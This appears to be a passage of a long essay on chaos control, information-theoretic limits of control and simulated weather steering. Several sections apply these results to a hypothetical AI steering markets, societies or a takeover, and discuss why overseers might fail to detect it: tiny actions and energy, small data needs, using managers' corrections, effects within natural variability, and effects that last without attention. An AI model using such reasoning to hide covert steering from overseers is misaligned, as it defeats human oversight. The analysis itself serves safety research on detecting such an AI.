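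In *Controlling Chaos Using Edge Computing Hardware*, Kent, Barbosa and Gauthier (2024) controlled a chaotic electronic circuit with a small reprogrammable chip. They first injected a random current into the circuit and recorded how its voltages responded. They used 2,000 data points to fit a machine-learning model, with only ten adjustable numbers, that predicts what the circuit will do next. Then, every 5 microseconds, the chip used its latest measurements of two voltages to calculate and apply a current to bring one of them to the desired value.

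| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Characteristic timescale of the circuit | 24 microseconds |
| Time between corrections | 5 microseconds |
| Time to run the model | 0.05 microseconds |
| Delay from the signal hardware | about 3.2 microseconds |
| Power used by the model | 5 milliwatts |
| Power used by the whole board | 1,384 milliwatts |

Nearly all the delay came from getting signals into and out of the chip rather than from the calculation. The model needed about 25 billionths of a joule for each correction. A controller can therefore be simple and use little energy even when it makes 200,000 corrections a second.

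The chip held the circuit at a steady state where an earlier version of delayed feedback had failed to hold it. It also switched the circuit rapidly between two other steady states and made one voltage follow a random path. On that path, the chip's typical error was 14 millivolts, compared with 25 for a simpler controller that had no model of the circuit.

### Targets the system would not follow by itself

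The original method needs only tiny pushes because its target is a motion that the system could follow anyway. Other targets need a larger, sustained force. In the chip experiment, holding the circuit at one of its two outer steady states took a typical current of about 5 microamperes, while making it follow the random path took about 30. An AI trying to keep a chaotic system in a state that the system would never sustain naturally would therefore need strong actuators as well as good measurements.

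Ravishankar, Restrepo and Skardal (2026), in *Dynamics tuning with reservoir computer control*, studied a related problem, in which the system changes while the controller tries to hold it. They trained a small neural network on a system's responses to known disturbances. The network could then estimate an unknown disturbance from the system's behaviour, and the controller pushed in the opposite direction.

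In one simulation, the system began in a regular cycle, and the researchers changed a parameter that would normally have made the system chaotic. The controller kept it close to the original cycle. The error grew with the size of the change and fell as they raised the gain, which sets how strongly the controller responds. A gain of 10 cancels about 91% of a slowly changing disturbance, and a gain of 100 cancels about 99%. The controller has to keep applying force to offset the changed parameter for as long as the change lasts.

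The same controller could also keep a system chaotic when a changed parameter would otherwise have made it regular. It preserved the general pattern of the motion rather than an exact path. Keeping a system to a type of behaviour is a looser goal than choosing its state at every moment, and many practical goals may be of this kind.

Two other approaches also don't rely on existing orbits. *Chaos and Parrondo's paradox* (2026) describes an AI system that learned by trial and error to control the Lorenz equations, a simple chaotic model of convection. The system switched a parameter between two values. Each value produces chaos when held constant, but switching between them created a stable orbit that had not existed before.

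The other approach, called partial control, only tries to keep a system within a region. *From Basins to safe sets* (2026) explains that the controller can do this with pushes weaker than the disturbances. It keeps the system within a "safe set", a collection of states chosen so that, after any disturbance, a smaller push is enough to return the system to the set. The controller can use weaker pushes because it doesn't try to control where in the region the system goes.

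### Trading speed, prediction and force

The formula for the permitted gap puts numbers on the trade-off between speed, prediction and force that a commenter on the pinball post described. A stronger push widens the window *w*, a better measurement reduces the error η, and any delay comes off the total. For the logistic map at *r* = 3.9, a controller that calculates its corrections exactly could wait this long between them:

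| Measurement error | Largest change in *r* | Delay | Longest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.05 | none | 2 steps |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | none | 13 steps |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 5 steps | 8 steps |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.005 | none | 9 steps |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.05 | none | 20 steps |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0005 | none | 13 steps |

If a controller's measurements become a hundred times more accurate, it can make each correction a hundred times smaller while correcting just as often. If it keeps its corrections at full strength instead, it can wait only 20 steps between them, up from 13. So an AI with far better sensors than its overseers expected could make each action much smaller, but it could not act much less often.

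Speed can replace prediction in a similar way. The simpler controller in the chip experiment used the circuit's last measured state as its prediction. This is a good guess if the next correction comes soon enough, and near the two outer steady states this controller did about as well as the one with the model. On the random path, the circuit changed too much in 5 microseconds, and the controller with the model did better. When Kent and colleagues added further delay on that path, the simpler controller could no longer keep the circuit on it, while a version of the model that predicted two steps ahead still worked with up to 4 extra microseconds.

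These tradeoffs have limits, because no sensor can detect a disturbance that has not happened yet. If random disturbances of up to 0.0001 hit the logistic map at every step, even a controller with perfect measurements could not safely wait more than five steps between corrections unless the earlier cap on *r* were loosened.

A longer gap between corrections does not reduce the total information the controller needs. If it corrects at every step, it can hold *x* with readings accurate to about half the distance *w*, but if it corrects only every 13 steps, each reading has to be accurate to about a five-thousandth of *w*.

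## How much information a controller needs

A controller needs the same total amount of information no matter how often it measures, because the system keeps producing new uncertainty and the controller must keep removing it. Information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, measures both the information and the uncertainty in bits.

The *entropy* of a system is the amount of uncertainty about its state. If the state *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p*(*x*), the entropy is

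*H*(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a system with eight equally likely states has three. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess. For a continuous quantity, such as *x* in the logistic map, halving its possible range reduces its entropy by one bit.

*Mutual information*, *I*(*X*;*C*), is the average amount by which the uncertainty about *X* falls when someone learns *C*. Here *X* is the state of the system and *C* is the action the controller chooses after measuring it. A sensor that reports on something unrelated to *X* provides no mutual information, however much data it sends.

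### One bit removed for each bit measured

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that applies to any controller:

Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*(*X*;*C*)

The left-hand side is the entropy that a feedback controller removes from the system in one action. Δ*H*(open) is the most entropy that the controller could remove with any of the same actions without measuring. So each bit of information gained by measuring adds at most one bit to the entropy that the best open-loop control could remove.

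Their simplest example is a system with two equally likely states, 0 and 1, and a controller that can either leave it alone or flip it. Without a measurement, the controller can't make the state more predictable, since flipping the system leaves both states equally likely. If it measures the state, it can flip a 1 and leave a 0 alone, so the system always ends at 0. One bit of measurement has removed one bit of entropy. A sensor that is wrong 11% of the time provides only half a bit, so half a bit of entropy remains.

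The controller needs the measurement because flipping never sends two different states to the same state. A reset button that sends both states to 0 would work without measurement. In that case Δ*H*(open) is one bit and *I*(*X*;*C*) can be zero.

Touchette and Lloyd later gave a proof, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, that shows where the limit comes from. The measurement reduces the average uncertainty from *H*(*X*) to *H*(*X*) − *I*(*X*;*C*). The controller then acts as an open-loop controller would if it had started with this lower uncertainty, so its action removes at most Δ*H*(open). For someone who knows which action the controller chose, the remaining uncertainty is therefore at least *H*(*X*) − *I*(*X*;*C*) − Δ*H*(open), and for anyone else it is at least as large. The total reduction from *H*(*X*) is therefore at most *I*(*X*;*C*) + Δ*H*(open),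 which is the theorem.

The theorem needs the words "at its best" because a measurement can also make an action more effective. Suppose a system has four equally likely states, A to D. One action sends both A and B to A and leaves C and D alone. Another sends both C and D to A and moves A and B to two different states other than A. Without a measurement, each action removes only half a bit of uncertainty. With a one-bit sensor that distinguishes A or B from C or D, the controller can always reach A, which removes both bits. The theorem still holds, because either action could remove a full bit without the sensor if the system were equally likely to start in either of the two states which that action sends to A.

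### Why a chaotic system needs a steady supply

Touchette and Lloyd applied the theorem to the method of Ott and colleagues, which holds the logistic map near its fixed point by small changes to *r*. Suppose the map is chaotic at every value of *r* available to the controller. A small range of possible values of *x* then stretches on average by a factor of 2^λ per step, where λ is the Lyapunov exponent in bits (the usual value divided by ln 2). An open-loop controller does best by choosing the *r* with the smallest exponent, λ(min), but uncertainty about *x* still grows by λ(min) bits per step. To stop that growth, the controller must measure at least λ(min) bits per step.

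Dividing up the range gives the same result. Suppose *x* could be anywhere in a range of width ε, and a sensor divides that range into *m* equal parts and reports which part contains *x*. That part then stretches to a width of 2^λ ε/*m*, and the controller steers it back to the target. The range grows unless *m* is at least 2^λ.

In one simulation, Touchette and Lloyd switched the controller on at step 50 and off at step 150, and the instability returned as soon as it was off. They also simulated about 10,000 controlled copies of the map with sensors of different precision. The range in which the controller held *x* widened in proportion to the sensor's error. The range was close to the theoretical minimum when the sensor rounded its readings, and clearly wider when the sensor added random noise.

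Their minimum is too low for a controller that keeps *x* very close to the fixed point, because they averaged the exponent over the whole attractor. At *r* = 3.929, this average corresponds to stretching by a factor of 1.73 per step, or 0.79 bits. Near the fixed point, deviations grow by a factor of 1.929 per step, so the controller needs 0.95 bits per step.

The theorem covers a single action, but a controller that measures the same system repeatedly can partly predict each reading from earlier readings and its own actions. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (Cao and Feito, 2012) explains that only the part of each reading the controller couldn't predict helps to remove further entropy. A camera that films an almost motionless scene all day sends a lot of data but very little new information.

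### The data-rate theorem

Engineers came to a similar limit by asking how fast a connection a controller needs when its sensor is somewhere else. The answer for linear systems is the *data-rate theorem*. In a linear system, there are typically certain directions in which each step simply multiplies a deviation by a fixed number, the eigenvalue *a* for that direction. The direction is unstable if the magnitude of *a* is greater than 1. The minimum data rate, in bits per step, is

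*R*(min) = Σ log₂ |*a*|,

where the sum covers all the unstable directions. At any higher rate, a suitable controller can hold the system. Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, credit the earliest versions to Wong and Brockett and to Baillieul.

At each step, the region in which the state might lie stretches by the product of the unstable eigenvalues. A message of *R* bits can single out one of at most 2^*R* parts of that region, so if the region stretches by more than 2^*R*, the uncertainty grows whatever the controller does. Stable directions require no information, because deviations in them die out. Yang and Liberzon (2025) note in *Topological entropy of nonlinear time-varying systems* that the minimum rate at which the controller must receive information equals the uncontrolled system's topological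 entropy, the rate at which the system generates information.

Near the logistic map's fixed point at *r* = 3.9, deviations grow 1.9-fold per step. A controller therefore needs at least log₂ 1.9, or about 0.93, bits per step to hold the map there, so one yes-or-no answer per step is just enough. Each step stretches the range of possible values of *x* by a factor of 1.9, and a sensor that reports which half contains *x* then halves it, so the range shrinks by 5% per step. A controller that acts only every 13 steps needs about 12 bits each time, which is the same rate per step.

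More information allows tighter control. Suppose a random disturbance shifts *x* by up to *d* in either direction at every step. The range of uncertainty settles at 20*d* with one yes-or-no answer per step, and at slightly less than *d* with two. *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) proves a general version of this for linear systems. It shows that noise does not affect the minimum information rate needed to keep deviations from growing without limit, but does affect the rate needed to keep them below a chosen size.

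These minimums can be very low. On Brook and colleagues' simulated spacecraft orbit, deviations grow 480-fold per loop, and cancelling that growth takes about 9 bits per loop, little more than one typed character every two weeks. Real tracking systems send far more, partly because their operators don't know in advance which few bits will matter.

A controller may still have to measure a system whose minimum data rate is zero. Yang and Liberzon describe a system in which deviations grow in proportion to time instead of exponentially. Its entropy is zero, but it is still unstable. A controller could stabilize it with an arbitrarily low data rate, but would have to keep measuring it occasionally. So non-chaotic systems can also need feedback, though chaos makes the need much more urgent.

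### Staying in a region can cost less than following an orbit

A controller may only want to keep a system within some region, whatever it does there. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, measures the information needed for this by *invariance entropy*. Imagine a list of plans, each of which fixes the controller's actions for the next τ steps. From every starting state in the region *Q*, at least one plan on the list must keep the system in *Q* for all τ steps. Let *r*(τ) be the length of the shortest such list. A controller that receives *n* bits can distinguish at most 2^*n* cases, so it can choose among at most 2^*n* plans. The invariance entropy is the number of bits per step that this choice takes in the long run:

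*h*(*Q*) = lim (1/τ) log₂ *r*(τ) as τ → ∞.

A simplified game of pinball shows what determines this number. Suppose each bounce stretches the range of the ball's possible positions fivefold. One fifth of the new range falls on each of the other two disks, and the ball leaves the game from the remaining three fifths. A fixed plan keeps the ball in play for one bounce from two fifths of the starting positions, and for τ bounces from (2/5)^τ of them. The controller therefore needs at least (5/2)^τ plans to cover all starting positions, and choosing among them takes at least log₂ 2.5, or about 1.3, bits per bounce.

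The stretching alone would require log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. The difference is the one bit needed to choose between two disks. The controller can leave that choice to chance, because the ball stays in play either way.

Kawan proved a bound of this form for a class of chaotic sets:

information needed ≥ total instability − instability that does not lead out of the set

The total instability is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents. The second term measures how unpredictably the system moves while it remains in the set. Both terms depend on which parts of the set the system visits most, and the bound is the smallest difference between them over all possible patterns of visits.

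On an attractor the difference is zero, so the controller needs no information to keep the system there. If the system starts elsewhere in the region, the controller may first have to bring it close to the attractor. In the cases Kawan analyses, a finite list of plans is enough for this, and afterwards the controller doesn't need to act. The weather, for instance, changes chaotically from day to day but stays within its usual range without anyone correcting it.

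Holding one unstable periodic orbit costs the full amount. The motion along a single orbit is completely predictable, so there is nothing to subtract.

Kawan's example is a version of the Hénon map,

(*x*, *y*) → (5 − 0.3*y* − *x*², *x*).

Almost every starting point near the map's chaotic set eventually leaves the neighbourhood. Kawan cites an earlier numerical study that put the minimum information rate for preventing this at about 0.696. A check against the set's shortest orbits shows that this figure is in natural logarithms, so the rate is about one bit per step. The map also has two unstable fixed points, which multiply deviations by 3.27 and 5.91, and holding the system at either of them requires a higher rate.

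| System | Goal | Minimum information |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic map, *r* = 3.9 | Keep *x* between 0 and 1 | None |
| Logistic map, *r* = 3.9 | Hold the fixed point | 0.93 bits per step |
| Simplified pinball | Keep the ball in play | 1.3 bits per bounce |
| Simplified pinball | Follow one chosen route | 2.3 bits per bounce |
| Kawan's Hénon map | Stay near the chaotic set | About 1 bit per step |
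| Kawan's Hénon map | Hold one of the fixed points | 1.7 or 2.6 bits per step |

Kawan proved that a controller can reach the bound in two extreme cases, an attractor and a single periodic orbit. For cases in between, such as staying near the Hénon map's chaotic set, no general proof existed, so the true requirement could be higher.

A controller with a looser goal can need even less information. Kawan and Yüksel define a version of the measure for a controller that only has to keep the system in a region for a certain fraction of the time, and only with a certain probability. Lowering either the fraction or the probability never increases the information needed.

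How much an AI would have to measure therefore depends on the outcome it is trying to produce. It would need no information to keep a market volatile if the market stayed volatile on its own. Holding one share at a chosen price would require new information for as long as the AI kept trying. Many of the outcomes people fear from a takeover are broad conditions, such as humans no longer being in charge, which may or may not last without further control.

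### Information is different from force

None of these minimums depends on how large the controller's actions are. At *r* = 3.9, the controller needs at least 0.93 bits per step whether it holds *x* within 0.005 of the fixed point or within a billionth, even though the tighter hold requires corrections about five million times smaller. The theorems therefore give an overseer no reason to expect large actions from an AI that is steering a chaotic system.

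Force can replace information when it makes different states converge, as the reset button does. The motor that keeps a double pendulum upright by shaking it also works this way. Actions that only move the system from one place to another require no less information when they are stronger.

The minimum applies to the controller's actions as well as its measurements. Invariance entropy counts the plans needed, so the controller must be able to carry out at least that many different sequences of actions. A controller that measured constantly but took the same actions whatever it measured would do no better than an open-loop one.

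Physics also sets a minimum on the energy a controller uses, but that minimum is far too small to help anyone detect the controller. By Landauer's principle, which Cao and Feito discuss, erasing one bit of memory takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature, that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Even the very energy-efficient model on Kent and colleagues' chip used roughly nine trillion times as much for each correction.

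The amount of data can be small too. To keep a million independent quantities under control when their errors double every day, an AI would need at least a million bits a day, or 125 kilobytes, which is less than a typical phone photo. But the bits have to describe the right quantities, so finding a sensor for each quantity could be much harder than transmitting the data.

The theorems also don't specify who does the measuring or whether anyone could notice it. If a company's managers already correct most deviations, their corrections are part of the system the AI has to control. Suppose deviations would grow by a factor of 1.9 per step without the managers but shrink by half with them. The minimum information the AI needs then falls from 0.93 bits per step to zero, because the managers supply the feedback.

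### Assumptions that a social system would break

The exact figures rest on assumptions that would fail for an economy, a government or public opinion:

- **The controller knows how the system works.** If it is unsure whether a deviation grows by 1.8 or by 2.0 per step, its forecasts add uncertainty of their own. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) derives a separate bound for this case.
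- **The rules stay the same.** People learn, change laws and react to being steered. Yang and Liberzon describe the link between entropy and data rates as largely unexplored for systems whose rules change over time.
- **The sensor sees the exact state, and its messages arrive without errors or delay.** Over a noisy connection, *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that each unstable direction needs its own reliable stream of messages.
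- **The instability has a simple structure.** Kawan's bound requires every direction in the system to stretch or shrink at a definite exponential rate. Kawan notes that most systems do not meet this condition.
- **Nobody else is steering.** In a society, other people also measure and act, and some would oppose the AI's goal.

An AI with a poor model, unreliable sources or active opponents would usually need more information than the formulas give. Nobody can calculate how much more, because nobody has identified a society's unstable directions or measured their growth rates.

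Touchette and Lloyd's theorem rests on much weaker assumptions, requiring only that the system's possible states and the effects of each action have probabilities, so it could also apply to a society. But it gives little reason to expect a controller to measure a society constantly, because people and institutions have many actions that work like the reset button. A government can stop trading by closing the stock exchange, whatever the prices were the day before. An AI with that kind of power could remove much of the uncertainty about a society's state without measuring that state.

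## Steering simulated weather

Weather is the best-studied large chaotic system that people have tried to steer. The oldest method, cloud seeding, releases particles such as silver iodide so that ice or droplets form around them. In September 1961 an aircraft carrying eight canisters of silver iodide flew into Hurricane Esther to try to weaken it (Sawada, Minamide and colleagues, *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, 2025). The US government continued such attempts for about two decades as Project Stormfury, but never established that they worked.

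A fully developed hurricane releases as much heat as a ten-megaton nuclear bomb every 20 minutes, according to a forecaster quoted in Fortune (2024), so nobody can expect to overpower one. But because weather is chaotic, a small, early push in the right place might be enough to steer it. So far researchers have tested this idea only in simulations.

### The control simulation experiment

Someone who runs a weather simulation knows its exact state and can look up its future, which no real controller could do. *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) avoids this problem by hiding one simulation, which stands for nature, from the controller. The controller can add small pushes to the hidden simulation but receives only noisy observations of it, as a weather forecaster would.

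The experiment used Lorenz's three equations of 1963 for both the simulated weather and the forecasts of it. Their attractor looks like the two wings of a butterfly. The system circles in one wing for a while, taking about 75 time steps per loop, and then switches unpredictably to the other. The controller had to keep it in one wing, as a stand-in for preventing an unwanted change in the weather.

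1. Every eight steps, the controller observes all three variables, with a typical error of 1.4 in each.
2. It combines the observations with its earlier forecasts to make three slightly different estimates of the current state. The resulting estimate is typically off by 0.32.
3. It runs a forecast from each of the three, in the most successful version for about 300 steps, or four loops.
4. If no forecast switches wings, it does nothing until the next observation.
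5. If at least one does, it compares a forecast that switches with one that stays. The difference between them sets the direction of the push, and the controller pushes nature by a fixed amount at each of the next seven steps.
6. It then observes nature again and repeats the process.

Miyoshi and Sun did 40 runs for each combination of settings, and each run lasted 1,000 of these cycles. They counted a run as successful only if nature never left its wing. (An account in Physics World's *Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system* gives the success rate as a share of the time, but it is a share of the runs.) With 300-step forecasts, the results were:

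| Size of each push | Successful runs out of 40 |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 |
| 0.03 | 39 |
| 0.04 | 37 |
| 0.05 | 39 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 33 |
| 0.3 | 29 |
| 0.4 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 21 |

Without control, the system moves by about 0.96 per step. Pushes that approach this size do more harm than good in some cycles, especially when the forecast wrongly predicted that the system would leave its wing.

Forecast length mattered as much as push size. Control rarely worked with forecasts shorter than about 190 steps. The system takes about 170 steps on average to switch, so a shorter forecast often gives the warning too late.

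The controller can steer the system with pushes of 0.04, only an eighth of the error in its estimate, because it makes several of them. The earlier result that a push must be larger than the measurement error applies to a single push. Seven pushes in roughly the same direction add up to 0.28, nearly as large as the error, and the controller can correct its course in the next cycle. Its goal is also loose, since it only has to keep the system in one wing.

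Small pushes also have to build up over several cycles. Miyoshi and Sun repeated the experiment but left out every push that had seemed to fail, meaning that nature was still heading for a switch afterward. When the pushes were small, this markedly lowered the success rate.

When the controller observed only the variable *x*, all 40 runs succeeded at every push size from 0.03 to 0.1, although its estimates were nearly three times less accurate. Less certain forecasts differ more from one another, so the controller probably started pushing earlier. Observing the system every 25 steps instead of every eight gave broadly similar results. Both intervals are much shorter than the Lyapunov time of these equations, which is about 110 steps.

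### Shorter forecasts and stronger pushes

*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) extended the method to a model with 40 variables. The controller prevented extreme events in this model even though it observed only part of the system.

Kawasaki and Kotsuki (2024), in *Leading the Lorenz 63 system toward the prescribed regime*, applied model predictive control, a standard engineering method, to the butterfly. The controller calculates the weakest series of pushes that keeps its forecast within bounds, applies them until the next observation, then calculates a new series. With 50 forecasts of only 20 steps each, the controller kept the system in one wing in 99.0% of 1,000 runs. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, a quarter as long as Miyoshi and Sun's.

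The shorter forecasts required stronger pushes, which peaked at about 0.4 per step in the run that Kawasaki and Kotsuki illustrate. When they set the controller to keep pushes below 0.2, the success rate fell to 93.2%. When the controller could push only one variable, it succeeded in 95.6% of runs with *y*, 78.9% with *x* and 2.0% with *z*. Pushing only *z* had worked well in Miyoshi and Sun's experiment, probably because their longer forecasts gave the system time to amplify the pushes.

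In both experiments, the controller's forecasts used the same equations as nature. Liu, Huang and Lall, in *Targeted Adaptive Chaos Control of Regimes and Eddy Strength*, tried to represent a faulty model by adding random noise at every step. Their controller acts only where the system is especially unstable, as measured by a local version of the Lyapunov exponent. It kept the system in one wing of the butterfly for 2,000 steps, pushing at only 201 of them. In a run that started near the boundary between the wings, the controller had difficulty at first, and its early pushes were often more than twice as large as most of those in the other run.

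Random noise is a mild test, because a real model also has systematic faults that push its forecasts in the same direction every time. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, added seasons to a slightly more realistic model of the jet stream. It also tested a trigger that the controller could learn from observations alone, by estimating the probability that the system is about to enter a dangerous regime. Much like the original trigger, this one tended to fire when the system was strongly unstable.

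### A simulated cyclone

Sawada and colleagues applied the method to a realistic atmospheric model, which they believe nobody had done before. They simulated an idealised tropical cyclone in an area 2,000 km square, with a 5 km grid. One run represented the real atmosphere, and the controller used 100 others as forecasts. Every hour for three days, the controller chose where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air within 500 km of the storm's centre. The aim was to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals.

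The researchers ran six experiments that differed in how tightly they restricted the area of each intervention. The storm weakened in all but the most tightly restricted one. The controller could work with patches smaller than 1,000 km², about a hundredth of the area that an earlier study of ocean cooling had found necessary, but it had to keep moving them around the storm as the storm changed.

The controller had far better measurements than any available for real weather. It observed wind, humidity and temperature at every second grid point in each direction, or about a million points an hour. It also made its forecasts with the same model that generated the simulated weather.

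Other studies of realistic models have looked for single interventions that reduce rainfall. *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024) treats the effect of a push as proportional to its size, which is accurate only for small pushes and short periods. In *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025), strong pushes to a single grid box sometimes broke the model's physics and made the simulation fail.

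### Weather Jiu-Jitsu

In the most ambitious proposal, *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) want to redirect storms and other extreme weather by pushing the winds that carry them, days in advance and often far away. They choose where to push by looking for places where neighbouring parcels of air separate fastest, then use Aurora, a deep-learning weather model, to forecast the effects of the push.

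In simulations of three past events, a single push at two or three places changed the weather each time. Hurricane Sandy, which struck New Jersey in 2012, shifted by about 322 km. The Texas freeze of 2021 was about 10 °C warmer at its coldest. The atmospheric river (a long band of moist air) that brought floods to California in 2022 carried about 5% less water.

*Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model* (Huang, 2026) examines the Sandy case in more detail. In the main experiment, simulated seeding heated the air in three areas of the Caribbean, each 600 km across, and Aurora then ran undisturbed for seven days. For the first five days, the storm's position differed from the run without seeding by only about 36 to 50 km. The storm then reached a region where a small difference decides whether it turns towards the coast or out to sea, and within two days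 the gap grew to 361 km. Pushes at randomly chosen places moved the storm by 98 km on average, while pushes at three well-chosen places in the Pacific, nearly 9,000 km away from it, moved it by more than 500 km.

These pushes were large by ordinary standards. In the Caribbean, the air warmed by 13 to 21 °C, depending on height. The simulated seeding froze 60% of the available water vapour, and when Huang reduced this to a nearly realistic 10%, the storm moved by only 9 km. Huang therefore presents the results as a study of the atmosphere's sensitivity, and says that current cloud seeding could not produce such pushes.

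The experiments also provide little evidence about feedback, because each used one push and no corrections. Sawada and colleagues criticise earlier studies for comparing simulations with and without a push, which assumes that the controller can predict the weather perfectly. The Aurora experiments have the same weakness. In *'Weather jiujitsu' could help us combat extreme weather* (ASU News, 2026), Upmanu Lall, who co-wrote the proposal, says the team still has to demonstrate continuous control, in which it observes the result of each nudge before choosing the next.

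It is also unclear whether the real atmosphere would respond as Aurora does. The model does not enforce physical laws such as conservation of energy, and its training data included the period when Sandy occurred. Like other AI weather models, it may underestimate how fast small errors grow, or react to changes that would make no difference to real weather. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) cites evidence that tampering with the data from a single satellite could mislead such a model, and describes an attempt to find pushes that do not exploit such faults.

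In Gizmodo's *Wild New Study Claims We Can Nudge Hurricanes Away From Land*, Kerry Emanuel, an atmospheric scientist at MIT, said that the weaker a single push is, the earlier it must come and the less predictable its result. He also pointed out that Sandy's new track still passed dangerously close to Nantucket and Cape Cod.

### How the experiments compare

| Study and system | Measurements | What the controller observes | Pushes | If the pushes stop | If the model is wrong |
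|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyoshi and Sun, butterfly | Every 8 or 25 steps | One to three of the 3 variables, with errors | 0.03 to 0.05 worked best, on 7 of every 8 steps during an alert | Leaving out some pushes lowers the success rate | Not tested |
| Kawasaki and Kotsuki, butterfly | Every 8 steps | All 3 variables, with errors | Up to about 0.4 per step during an alert | Not tested | Not tested |
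| Liu and colleagues, butterfly | Every step | All 3 variables | Mostly below 0.5, on 201 of 2,000 steps | Not tested | Still works with random noise |
| Sawada and colleagues, cyclone | Every hour | About a million points, with small errors | About 0.5 g of vapour removed per kg of air, hourly for 72 hours | Not tested | Not tested |
| Huang, Hurricane Sandy | Once, at the start | The model's whole state | 13 to 21 °C of heating in three areas, once | The track keeps diverging for 7 days | Not tested |

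None of the studies with feedback switched the controller off. Without the controller, the butterfly system would sooner or later start switching wings again, because the pushes do not change its equations. But a storm needs no more steering once it has turned out to sea and died there.

The more serious gap is that the effect of a wrong model is untested. Frequent measurement can correct a forecast that has drifted, but it can't show that the controller's pushes have a different effect from the one the model predicts.

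### What a real attempt would need

Huang and colleagues report that control took less than 2% of the system's total energy, but this figure comes from the simple models. In those models, the energy percentage is the square of the push divided by the square of the system's state, so 2% corresponds to a push about 14% as large as the state. It does not measure how many joules a real storm would require.

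Warming all the air in the Sandy experiment's three Caribbean areas by the reported amounts would take roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ joules, or nearly a month of the world's energy use. The true figure is lower because the simulated seeding affected only humid air. Nobody would have to supply this heat, since water vapour releases it when it freezes. But existing seeding programmes increase rain or snow by 5 to 15% over at most 10,000 km², while the three areas together cover about 850,000 km².

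Temperature is an even more basic obstacle. Silver iodide forms ice only in cloud several degrees below freezing. Most of the effect on Sandy came from heating air about 3 km up, and over the Caribbean the air at that height is well above freezing. Emanuel also doubts that seeding is the best tool, because it works only in certain conditions.

Lall suggests using lasers to guide lightning to a chosen spot, which he says could release up to a terawatt-hour. By common estimates, that is about as much energy as all the lightning on Earth releases in a day. Another scientist, Eugenia Kalnay, suggested to Physics World that wind turbines could push the air by briefly changing their drag, but stressed that this was hypothetical.

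Sawada and colleagues' smaller interventions would also be a large undertaking. Drying the lowest 500 metres of air over 1,000 km² by half a gram per kilogram means removing roughly 300,000 tonnes of water, and the controller would have to do this at a new place every hour. One option is to spread a thin film on the sea to slow evaporation. Such films have cut evaporation by up to half in ideal conditions, but nobody knows how well they would work on the open ocean in a storm.

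Any real attempt would also need measurements of the storm and of the places where the pushes begin. Huang and colleagues suggest combining satellites, weather balloons, aircraft and drones, but have not worked out the minimum measurements needed. They hope eventually to test the method on a storm that stays over the open ocean.

Governments already run large programmes with more modest aims. China and the United Arab Emirates seed clouds to increase rain, and China also does so to prevent hail. In field experiments in 2017, researchers traced the whole process from the release of silver iodide to snow on the ground. Japan has a research programme that aims to show by 2050 that people can control extreme weather. None of these programmes has yet steered a large storm.

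### Control that stays within the normal range

Miyoshi and Sun write that they would like to "control the weather within its natural variability", for example by moving extreme rain to a place where it does less damage. In their experiment, the controlled system stays in a wing that it would often visit anyway.

Such control is hard to notice from the weather alone. A storm steered to pass 300 km offshore looks like any other storm that missed the coast. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* notes that there is only one atmosphere, so nobody has an undisturbed copy for comparison. An observer would have to look for a pattern across many such outcomes, or find the equipment that produced them.

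## Lasting effects that need no further steering by their author

People achieve lasting things in a world full of chaotic systems, so chaos cannot make lasting effects impossible. One forum post makes this point with a parody of the argument from chaos: achieving goals requires predicting the world, chaotic systems are common and nobody can predict them for long, so a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) is impossible. The same reasoning would prove humans impossible, yet humans have built cities and eradicated smallpox.

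A defender could answer that humans have already found most of the world's predictable patterns, leaving little except chaos for an AI to exploit. The post's author replies that any such argument must still allow for the further progress people expect humans to make.

This is a good objection to the claim that chaos would prevent a takeover, but a weaker one to step 3 of the argument for detection, which holds that an AI must keep measuring and acting for as long as it means to hold its course. Many human achievements last only because people keep measuring and correcting. A city without repair crews, for example, soon decays. To be an exception to step 3, an AI needs effects that last without its attention, and it can get them in at least five ways.

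### Removing the chaos by shaking

An upside-down pendulum falls over at the slightest disturbance, but fast vibration can hold it up. Stephenson predicted this in 1908, and the physicist Pyotr Kapitza rediscovered and explained it in 1951. In *Kapitza's Pendulum*, Butikov derives the effect from the forces involved.

A rigid rod of length *l* has a weight of mass *M* at the top and a pivot at the bottom. A motor moves the pivot up and down, so that its height above the midpoint of its motion is *z* = *a* cos ω*t*. The rod leans at an angle θ from upright.

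1. Relative to the pivot, the weight feels an extra vertical force, like the one a passenger feels in a lift. This force is *M*ω²*z*, so it points up when the pivot is high and down when the pivot is low. Over a full cycle it averages to zero.
2. The weight hardly moves during each fast vibration. When the pivot rises, the rod therefore leans slightly further over, and when the pivot drops, the rod stands slightly straighter. This changes the horizontal distance between pivot and weight, the lever on which the force acts, by *z* sin θ cos θ.
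3. The upward force therefore always has a longer lever than the downward force. The average result is a torque (turning force) of ½*Ma*²ω² sin θ cos θ towards upright.
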